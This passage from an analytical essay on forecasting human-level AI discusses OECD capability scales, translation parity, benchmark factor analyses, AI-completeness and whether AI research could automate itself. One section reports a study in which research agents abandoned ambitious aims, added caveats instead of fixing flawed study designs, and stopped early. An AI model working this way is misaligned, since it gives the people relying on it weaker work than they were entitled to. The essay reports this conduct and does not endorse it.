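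| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots handle structured settings | Many complex tasks in unstructured settings |

None of the nine abilities had reached human level, so the median-subfield criterion was far from met on this list. But on Hanson's list, constraint satisfaction had passed human level by the 1990s. The OECD describes planners and satisfiability solvers, which search for values that meet many logical conditions at once, as superhuman in well-defined domains. It treats them as part of problem solving, though, and rates them at level 2 because they need someone else to turn a messy situation into a formal problem. The same kind of program is therefore a finished subfield on Hanson's list but only an early stage of problem solving on the OECD's.

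The median of the OECD's scales also depends on how they are divided. Five scales are at level 2 and four at level 3, so the median is 2. Splitting any level-3 scale into three parts at the same level would raise the median to 3. Vision would be easy to split, because the experts who wrote that scale identified 32 component capabilities. They found about a third of these at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, and a few at level 4 or below level 1. Splitting vision into all 32 would therefore add entries at many levels, and the effect on the median would depend on how many were at each.

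The OECD also chose how many scales to include, drafting a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but leaving it out of the published set. The scales overlap. Full social interaction requires language and problem solving, and robotic intelligence requires nearly all the other capabilities, so weakness in language could lower several ratings at once. The OECD lists managing overlapping capabilities among the improvements still to be made.

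The ratings gathered at levels 2 and 3 partly because the experts built the scales by putting what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. Level 3 therefore doesn't mean three fifths of the way to human ability. Each rating also describes the best system of any kind, and no single system had the profile in the table. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025), language models led on language, AlphaZero on creativity, and symbolic programs on problem solving, where language models reached only level 1.

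The ratings are nearly two years old and predate the stronger reasoning models of 2025, which the OECD planned to cover in an early 2026 update. The ratings for problem solving and metacognition in particular are probably too low for today's systems. The structure of the list matters more here than the scores. The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which is the all-domains rule rather than a median.

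### Tasks studied and human abilities

The 2016 survey defined human level by the tasks that researchers in the area study, while the OECD defines it by the whole human ability. The two definitions can lead to very different ratings. A computer vision system may read postcodes almost perfectly, and a researcher who studies postcode reading could truthfully report human level. On the OECD's vision scale, the same system is at level 1 because it does one thing in tightly controlled conditions.

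Researchers also make their shared tests harder as AI improves, so an area may look just as far from human level after ten years of real progress. The survey's definition can therefore give a date that is too early if the tasks are narrow, or too late if respondents keep replacing solved tasks with harder ones. Hanson's instruction to use an old definition of the field guards against a date that is too late, but not against one that is too early.

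Machine translation shows how much a claim of human-level performance can depend on the details of the task. Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that Microsoft's system had matched professional human translators on a widely used set of news texts and done significantly better than non-professionals recruited online. A translation researcher asked when the field reached human level could reasonably have answered 2018.

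*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) examines the two definitions of parity behind the claim. Under the first, a machine has achieved parity if a bilingual judge considers its translation equal in quality to a human one. The second makes the first measurable by requiring that judges' scores for the machine and human translations of a test set show no statistically significant difference.

The second definition counts a failure to find a difference as equality, so a weak test makes parity easier to reach. Suppose human translations are 2 points better on a 100-point scale, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 independent scores for each side, the standard error of the difference is $25\sqrt{2/100} \approx 3.5$ points, so the test will usually miss the gap and the machine will achieve parity. With 5,000 scores for each side, the standard error is 0.5 points, a quarter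 of the gap, so the same machine will usually fall short of parity. Inconsistent judges have the same effect as a small sample, because they increase the standard deviation.

When researchers re-evaluated Microsoft's claim, they found that judges were less likely to rate the machine as equal to humans if they could read the sentences in context or were professional translators. *Attaining the Unattainable?* retested the claim in a setting meant to be fairer, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) returned to the question two years later.

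Context would matter, for example, when a Chinese sentence leaves out its subject, as often happens. A machine might supply "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next for the same person. A judge who sees each sentence alone would have no reason to object to either, but a reader of the whole article would notice the switch at once. Professional translators are also more likely to catch a sentence that reads smoothly but changes the meaning.

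Microsoft's claim was therefore about a narrower task than professional translation. Human-level translation of isolated news sentences, as judged by people who aren't translators, is a real achievement, and it can count under the survey's wording. But it doesn't show that the system could replace a publisher's translators or handle a contract or a novel. It also doesn't cover most of the world's languages. On the OECD's language scale, support for a set of languages with little available text first appears at level 4, and the rating for 2024 was level 3.

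The re-evaluations concern a system from 2018, and their results don't carry over to the language models of 2026, which can take in a whole document at once. Recent evidence on how widely AI can help translators is easier to find than evidence on parity. CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá*, a Czech trade-press article on an OECD skills report, lists translation and interpreting, along with programming, among the work most exposed to generative AI. In these fields, AI tools can do a large share of the tasks at least twice as fast as before. That figure measures speed, and it could hold even if a human translator checked every page. Translation may well have reached human level for common language pairs and ordinary texts, but exposure figures can't establish that, and they don't give a single date for translation as a whole.

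### Which human?

When Chinese-to-English translation reached human level also depends on which humans are the standard. Microsoft's system matched professionals and beat amateurs, but a typical English speaker can't translate Chinese at all. Compared with that person, machines reached human level as soon as any program produced something usable, well before 2018. The question about "roughly human level abilities" doesn't specify which comparison to use, so each respondent had to decide.

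Researchers in different subfields would probably choose different standards for human level. A speech recognition researcher is likely to think of an ordinary listener, and a medical imaging researcher of a radiologist. Each choice is sensible for its own subfield, but the median then combines the dates when subfields met different standards.

The OECD acknowledges this problem in its own scales, which sometimes compare AI with average human performance and sometimes with that of experts. On the creativity scale, a system as creative as the general population is at level 4, and level 5 requires the standard of world-class creators. On the manipulation scale, level 5 requires the efficiency of a skilled human. The vision scale refers only to human vision, which is reasonable because most people see about equally well. A machine as creative as most people would therefore fall short of level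 5 for creativity, while one that sees as well as most people would meet the standard for vision.

Raising the standard from a typical person to an expert delays some subfields more than others, so it can change their order as well as their dates. Suppose the five dates at the start of this section are for matching a typical person, and the last three subfields involve seeing and moving. An expert standard might leave those three at 2045, 2060 and 2070 but delay language from 2030 to 2050 and the second subfield, say mathematics, from 2032 to 2055. The median would then move from 2045 to 2055, and language would no longer be the first to reach human level.

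A standard that is reasonable for one subfield can also give strange results when applied to many. No one is an expert translator, mathematician, surgeon and engineer, so a machine with expert ability in half of the subfields would have a wider range of expertise than any person. A machine at the level of a typical person in half of them might be unable to do any skilled job. Both machines satisfy the median-subfield criterion, because "human level" can mean expert or typical ability. A skilled-worker standard falls between the two and is easier to test, since employers already judge whether people do their jobs adequately. But it works only for abilities that someone is paid to use, and many of the subfields in the 2016 survey don't correspond to any job outside AI research.

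## Whether subfields advance together

How people divide AI into subfields and what threshold they set would matter much less if all the subfields reached human level within a few years of one another.

There is good reason to expect subfields to advance together, because much of AI now depends on the same inputs: computation, data, and learning methods that work on almost any kind of data. When Hanson began his survey in 2012, specialists in constraint satisfaction and in robotic grasping had few tools in common, so progress in one area did little for the other. For language tasks, at least, this has changed. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, overtook specialised programs on many tasks that those programs had dominated, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. A cheaper chip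 or a better training method now helps translation, programming and question answering at once.

If shared inputs set the pace in every subfield, the median date has an advantage over the maximum. An error about one subfield can shift the median by at most one place in the order of dates, while the maximum depends entirely on the slowest subfield, where straight-line extrapolation is least reliable.

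### How close together common causes bring the dates

Suppose that 25 subfields all have the same expected date, $\mu$, but that each could reach human level earlier or later, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15 years. Part of this uncertainty comes from causes that the subfields share, and the rest is peculiar to each one:

$$T_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right).$$

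Here $Z$ stands for shared luck, such as how quickly computation gets cheaper, and $\varepsilon_i$ for luck in subfield $i$ alone. All are independent standard normal variables, so the correlation between any two subfields' dates is $\rho$. Because $Z$ moves every date by the same amount, it doesn't affect the gap between the median and the last date. That gap averages $1.97\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where 1.97 is the average distance from the median to the largest of 25 independent standard normal values.

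| Correlation between dates | Wait from the median to the 20th subfield | Wait from the median to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 years | 29 years |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 21 years |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 13 years |
| 0.95 | 3 years | 7 years |
| 0.99 | 1 year | 3 years |

These figures are illustrative, because the 15 years are invented and nobody has measured $\rho$. In this example, common causes shorten the wait for the last subfield less than one might expect. A correlation of 0.8 removes only a little over half of that wait, and reducing it to three years takes a correlation of 0.99. The wait for the twentieth subfield, which completes four fifths of the list, is five years at a correlation of 0.8. Someone like Hanson, who requires most subfields rather than half, would therefore get a similar date, but someone who requires all of them would not.

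Common causes make the median date a better guide to the other subfields, but they also make it harder to forecast. When the dates are independent, good and bad luck in different subfields largely cancel out, and the median has a standard deviation of only about 4 years. At a correlation of 0.8, the luck is mostly shared and doesn't cancel, so the standard deviation is about 14 years.

The assumption that all 25 subfields have the same expected date matters even more than $\rho$. If a forecaster expects human-level language processing in 2030 and human-level robotics in 2070, the two dates stay forty years apart even with a perfect correlation, because faster progress than expected brings both forward equally. The median is a good proxy only if the subfields have similar expected dates as well as shared causes.

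### One factor behind many test scores

Researchers can't correlate the arrival dates because most of them lie in the future, but they can check whether AI models that do well on one test also do well on others, as psychologists have long done with people. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

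A common way to summarise such correlations is to find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. This is the first principal component, and factor analysis looks for something similar. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

Twenty tests that correlate at 0.475, the middle of the human range, give a share of 50%, while five such tests give 58%. Comparisons between studies are rough because fewer tests produce a larger share from the same correlations.

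Several researchers have applied the same analysis to AI models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac used models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and chose tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, which compares models on standard tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected results for models released between 2019 and 2025. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) and *Messier* (2026) cover agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

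| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 models | 54 | 74% |
| *Messier* | 55 models | 5 groups of tests | 55% |
| Human ability tests | People | Various | 40–50% |

The 66% figure is Ilić and Gignac's result as reported by Krakauer. Other recent work mostly agrees that one factor dominates. In *One Capability or Many* (2026), the main factor accounts for 79% of the variation among a set of frontier models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 tests. Of those tests, 131 correlate positively with the main factor, although a second factor improves predictions of missing scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between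 pairs of tests. The median was 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, slightly below the 0.79 for tests from the same category.

*Messier* is the main exception. When its analysis uses individual tests instead of five groups, the first component's share falls to between 25% and 34%. Part of the fall may come from giving models the average rank on tests where they have no result, which tends to pull correlations towards zero. But agents may also have more varied strengths than models answering questions, and even the figure for the five groups is lower than in most of the other studies.

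### Size, date and money

Abilities appear more closely correlated in AI models than in people, partly because the models differ so much in size and age. A psychologist who tested toddlers and adults together would find very high correlations between abilities, because the adults would do better at everything. Epoch AI warns that, for the same reason, correlations will tend to be higher when the models tested have a wide range of release dates.

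Two studies estimate how much difference this makes. When Krakauer removed the linear trend in scores with release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a much larger sample of 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Researchers chose the tasks in that set because no language model at the time beat the average human rater on them. The average rank correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it fell to 0.48, about the same as for human abilities.

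Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability of language models is best explained as a proxy for their size. This weakens the case that these models have anything like human *g*, but it does much less damage to the argument from common causes, which needs only something that raises scores on many tests together. Size is a plausible candidate, since developers can make models larger as computation gets cheaper. Release date is less informative because it stands in for everything that has changed over time, including how much effort developers put into each ability.

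Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the common factor, though benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

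In a deep world, a slow subfield will probably advance along with the rest even if nobody works on it. In a contingent world, it will advance only if someone funds the work, and a subfield with little commercial use could fall decades behind.

Epoch AI found a small sign in its own data that a developer's focus can move some skills ahead of others. The first component of the test scores explained about half of the variation, and a second, barely significant one separated models that were good at multi-step computer work from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its success there apparently didn't carry over in full to mathematics. Epoch AI nevertheless combines 41 tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone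 for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the index's method, reports that one number per model predicts test scores well but can't fully describe what a model can do.

### What experienced workers found

Tests written for AI models may not represent human work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from O*NET's list of occupational tasks. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time the task takes. They then collected one or two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five of the study's 41 models. People with relevant job experience rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could accept the work without edits.

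The study covered 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Across all models, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Among the 22 job families, the share of answers that were at least minimally sufficient ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI progress was mostly a "rising tide", in which AI gets gradually better at many tasks at once, rather than "crashing waves", in which it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were similar in most job families. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over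 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The median success rate across the 22 job families is about 64%, so legal work, the slowest family, is 14 or 15 percentage points behind. The best models gained 8 to 10 points a year. If legal work improves at that pace, it will reach the median family's present level in a year and a half to two years. This estimate is approximate because the rates for job families include older and smaller models, but it is far less than the 29 years for independent dates. If the subfields of AI were as close together as these job families, the choice between the median and the maximum would hardly matter.

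But the study included only tasks that language models can address. Installation and repair comes first because the sample leaves out purely physical work. It could include writing up a fault but not replacing the broken part. Each prompt also had to contain all the information the task needed, which excluded work that depends on opening files or on long exchanges with other people. The screening selected tasks that one kind of AI can attempt, so it isn't surprising that this kind of AI improved at them together.

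Even among tasks done on a computer, AI doesn't always improve evenly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that success falls steeply as software tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues, who compare their results with METR's, think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks are more deterministic. Ordinary office tasks usually have many acceptable answers, but a program with a subtle bug may fail.

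### Improving together without arriving together

The main objection to using any of this evidence is that two abilities can improve in perfect step while one stays far below human level. Suppose that five successive models have these scores, and that a typical person scores 70 on the language test and 90 on the test of handling objects:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Typical person |
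|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Handling objects | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 90 |

The correlation between the language and object-handling scores is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all of the variation. Yet the third model reaches human level in language, while object-handling scores, which rise by two points per model, won't reach it until the forty-fourth. Calculating a correlation removes both the level of the scores and the rate at which they rise, because it subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread. It also doesn't use human scores. Similarly, children who are ahead in one ability tend to be ahead in others, but nearly all of them walk years before they can read.

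The 0.68 correlation that Epoch AI found between categories therefore should not be used as $\rho$ in the earlier formula, because it measures whether the same models do well on different tests. In that formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between two subfields' arrival dates across possible futures, and both subfields must also have the same expected date.

Ilić and Gignac draw a similar distinction. They point out that people at every level of ability show general intelligence in the psychologist's sense, and they cite a proposal to define artificial general intelligence by positive correlations rather than by human-level performance. A group of very weak models could meet that definition. The common factor is therefore a poor substitute for comparing AI with people to determine when it reaches human level.

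Real models also improve on many tasks together without reaching the same level on all of them. In Krakauer's data, scores on all the tests correlated positively, but scores on a general-knowledge test rose by 9 percentage points a year and scores on a competition mathematics test by 34. Kearns found that larger models did better on three groups of reasoning tasks, but that each group improved at a different model size. Simple counting and parsing improved first, then tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and finally tasks that require keeping track of several steps, which mostly only the largest models could do.

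Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor behind ten standard tests, and they also gave ten models and a small group of people classic neuropsychological tests in both text and images. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when it also had text. People scored about 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, and the format made no significant difference to them. On visual puzzles that require finding the missing cell in a grid, the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard tests. That result comes from very few models, all since replaced by newer ones, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, a strong common factor didn't guarantee human-level performance on tasks that people find easy.

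A defender of the median-subfield criterion can accept these examples and argue that the slow abilities will catch up. The straight line in the table of five models understates how fast handling objects will improve, because test scores often rise slowly at first and then quickly. More importantly, computation grows exponentially, so an ability that needs far more of it than another may arrive only slightly later. If handling objects takes a thousand times as much computation as language, and the computation used for the largest models grows fourfold every year, the delay is only five years. Kearns's results give this reply some support, since the groups of tasks that started improving at larger model sizes then improved more steeply.

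The reply is convincing for abilities that already respond to the shared inputs. These include language, programming and much of mathematics, and the ratings from Mertens and colleagues suggest that they also include most text-based office work. Even for these abilities, the delay depends on continued growth in computation. If computation grew only tenfold every 7.7 years, the same thousandfold difference would take 23 years to cover.

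The reply is much weaker for abilities that may need something other than more computation, such as physical data that nobody has collected or a method that nobody has invented. Robotics and long-term memory are the usual candidates. The factor studies can't show that more computation would be enough for these, because they test language models, mostly on tasks that such models can attempt. The second premise of the criterion, that subfields reach human level close together, therefore has good support within one large group of abilities but little across the whole list.

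This division makes the median less robust than it first appeared. Suppose a list has 25 subfields, and the text-based ones all reach human level around 2035 and the rest around 2065. The median date is around 2035 if 13 subfields are text-based, but around 2065 if only 12 are. An error about a single subfield still moves the median by just one place in the order, but that can now change the date by about thirty years.

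## Whether a few subfields could be enough

Katja Grace's *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (January 2015) lists nine possible explanations for a gap between two kinds of forecast. Researchers who gave a date directly expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. But most of the specialists Hanson had questioned thought their own subfield had come only 5–10% of the way to human level in twenty years, with little sign of acceleration. At that rate, the rest would take centuries.

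Most explanations for the difference between the two sets of answers concern the people surveyed and the questions they were asked. Hanson's sample was small, for example, and people who forecast their own projects directly tend to be too optimistic. But another explanation, about AI itself, is that researchers may think a few quickly advancing subfields will be enough to give AI every human skill, with no need to combine work from many subfields. Both sets of answers could then be right. Robotics might need almost four more centuries at its own pace, but human-level AI could still arrive in forty years if another subfield supplied what robotics lacked.

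Grace offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence that researchers believe it. There was also less need for this explanation after the 2016 survey, in which one version of the direct question gave the same date as the extrapolation. Still, it could be true whether or not researchers had it in mind, and then AGI could come long before the date AI Impacts calculated.

A few subfields might be enough in three ways. One subfield might be so demanding that a machine able to master it could do everything else. Human-level AI research might quickly produce the missing abilities. Or people might start to call a system AGI because of what it does best.

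### Problems that contain all the others

AI researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, such as many kinds of timetabling. Their answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all of them, because a program can quickly rewrite any one as any other. Computer scientists call this rewriting a reduction.

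*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) applies the same idea to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. The examiner can pose any AI problem as a question, so every AI problem reduces to the test, and the test is AI-complete on this definition.

Suppose that subfield $c$ is AI-complete. Once it reaches human level, a machine can handle every other subfield by reduction, so

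$$T_i \le T_c \quad \text{for every subfield } i.$$

This means that when an AI-complete subfield reaches human level, any subfields still below it do too. AI-completeness therefore can't make AGI arrive before the median subfield reaches human level, but it could make both happen much earlier than past progress would suggest.

Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete because they can state it formally. Most AI problems have no formal statement, so calling one AI-complete is a guess. Researchers have made this guess about computer vision, machine translation and understanding ordinary language, among others. The subfields that machines have already mastered give some idea of how reliable such guesses are.

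Constraint satisfaction is an especially useful case because it really is NP-complete, and many planning and design problems reduce to it. Machines had passed human level at it by the 1990s, but they didn't become generally intelligent, because people still had to turn each messy situation into a formal problem. A reduction gives a machine a new ability only if the machine can carry out the reduction itself, and that may take much of the intelligence the machine lacked.

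Chess was a weaker candidate, though some researchers in the 1960s had placed their hopes in it. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, but they did so with methods for searching through moves, which don't help a computer hold a conversation.

The Winograd Schema Challenge was a more careful attempt to find a task that needed common sense. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010, using pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. People make the switch without noticing, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. Each question used one sentence of a pair, chosen at random, so a rule like "pick the nearest noun" would be right half the time on average.

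*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance at a competition in 2016. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Both used language models trained on large amounts of text and then on problems of this kind.

The challenge's creators had believed that a system with the knowledge to answer these questions would know much more and could learn still more. They were in effect claiming that the task was close to AI-complete. Several colleagues doubted this from the start. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to one of the creators in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the creators, conclude that the doubters were right and that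 solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence".

Two studies from the time support them. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) notes that the successful systems had not shown that they could do other language tasks. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter method that gives a system credit only when it answers both sentences of a pair correctly. A program that always picks the first noun scores 50% on single sentences but zero on pairs. Under this method, and without special training on such problems, popular language models did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues attribute most of the earlier progress to that special training.

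These results apply to the models of 2019–2021. The same family of models later became good at a very wide range of language tasks, so the systems that beat the challenge were early versions of something more general. But no one could have known that from a high score on the challenge.

Language modelling has come closest to being a subfield in which success brings success in others. The task is to predict how a text continues, and people can pose many problems as unfinished texts. A text might contain a paragraph in Chinese followed by "In English, this means", or a theorem followed by "Proof". A good enough predictor would have to translate the paragraph and prove the theorem. This is the same reduction that makes the Turing test AI-complete, except that here nobody has to turn the problem into formal variables first.

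Even so, human-level language modelling does not amount to human-level performance in everything else. People are not especially good at guessing the exact next word, so a machine could match them at it and still translate badly. Models also did most tasks well only after developers trained them further, on instructions and on problems with checkable answers. And mastery of text has not given machines human-level ability to handle objects.

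No subfield that reached human level early has turned out to be AI-complete. The Turing test is a stronger candidate, but only because the examiner can ask about anything. That makes it about as broad as general intelligence, so it doesn't support the idea that a small part of AI will be enough for general intelligence.

### AI research as a source of the missing abilities

AI research differs from other subfields because its product is better AI. It could lead to AGI without containing the missing abilities, as long as it could create them. This would happen in four steps:

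1. AI reaches human level in AI research, probably by way of programming.
2. Large numbers of AI researchers, faster and cheaper than people, find better training methods.
3. The new methods produce more capable models, which are better researchers in turn.
4. These models reach human level in the subfields that were still far behind.

Many people in the field expect something like this. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes scientific discoveries. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample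 probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found some of them through publications on the subject.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of AI companies' own measures, which suggest that the first step is under way. Staff at Anthropic estimated that its model Claude made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

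None of these figures shows how much research AI can do alone. A hundredfold increase could take the share from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and the increase is in OpenAI's spending on AI coding, not in its discoveries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would still take 60% as long as before.

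Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit, and open web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

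The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the human authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the studies, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. None of the AI reviews they obtained recommended acceptance, yet they finished with hours to spare. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

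The study covered only two projects, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had also worked for months, so the study doesn't show what a person could have done in six days. Both models now have stronger successors. But the study does show that the answer depends heavily on which tasks represent AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that on problems with a fixed measure of success, such as making a program run faster, AI generally does better than people who have 8–40 hours. Judged by those tasks, AI may already do AI research at human level. It didn't reach that level in the study's two projects, which required the agents to decide what would settle a question.

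This is a problem for anyone who expects AI to master AI research early and expects that research to produce every other ability. The agents mainly failed at judging whether they had solved a problem, recognising dead ends and using time well. Nearly all skilled work requires these abilities. If they are among the last that AI acquires, human-level AI research will also come late, possibly after human-level performance in the median subfield.

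### Whether the loop is strong enough

The second and third steps form a loop, in which better AI does better research and so produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate with no further growth in human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their simplest estimate it requires

$$r \times a \times b > 1.$$

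Here $r$ is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. $a$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining test scores. $b$ measures how much the index rises as algorithms improve. They put it at about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.

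With these values, the condition is met if $a$ is above about 0.15, which means 15% more research effort for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Even if AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the gain is only about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

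A weaker loop can still speed up progress. On these figures, one extra point on the index leads to enough research for another 0.56 points, which add another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Over the long run, feedback would make progress a little more than twice as fast, although the fourfold estimate behind this is generous.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come with the last eight points, those points would have brought gains of 19% each, which is above the threshold. Their estimate is therefore good evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the whole period since early 2025, but weaker evidence against one now, and no evidence against one starting soon.

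Even a strong loop might not carry AI through the fourth step. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. They think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, mainly in work with easily checked answers, such as software, games and mathematics. Progress could then become very fast in subfields that were already ahead, while robotics and social interaction continued at their old pace. But they also describe how progress could spread to subfields where data is scarce, if a narrow system discovered a method of learning from very few examples.

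The loop could also stall. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that one free, the total cost would fall only by half. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect obstacles to slow self-improvement eventually, but say that nobody knows when. They discuss the loop mainly as a way for AI to advance after AGI. For AI research to supply the missing abilities, the loop would have to work before AGI, while the AI systems doing the research still have large gaps.

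Even if all four steps work, human-level AI research would cause AGI without being AGI, just as evolution produced human intelligence without having any of its own. If AI research reaches human level at $T_r$ and the last missing ability takes another $L$ years, then

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = T_r + L.$$

The delay $L$ could be short for an ability that needs only better software and existing data, but much longer for one that needs new robots or years of experience in the physical world. For someone worried about losing control of AI, $T_r$ may still matter more than the date of AGI.

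### Calling a system AGI because of its peaks

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that by reasonable standards some current systems are already generally intelligent. The philosophy site Daily Nous quotes their main arguments and carries replies from other philosophers in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans are generally intelligent, and a pocket calculator is not, despite its superhuman arithmetic. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They point out that current systems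 perform at expert level in many areas and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The calculator example shows that they don't think one strength is enough. Their argument depends on AI having many strengths across a wide range, and on explaining why its remaining weaknesses don't matter. They say AI doesn't need a body to be intelligent, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They say it doesn't need independent goals either, and compare it to an oracle that answers only when someone asks. They compare AI's need for huge amounts of data to a chess master who took ten years to reach a level that someone else reached in one, but who plays just as well.

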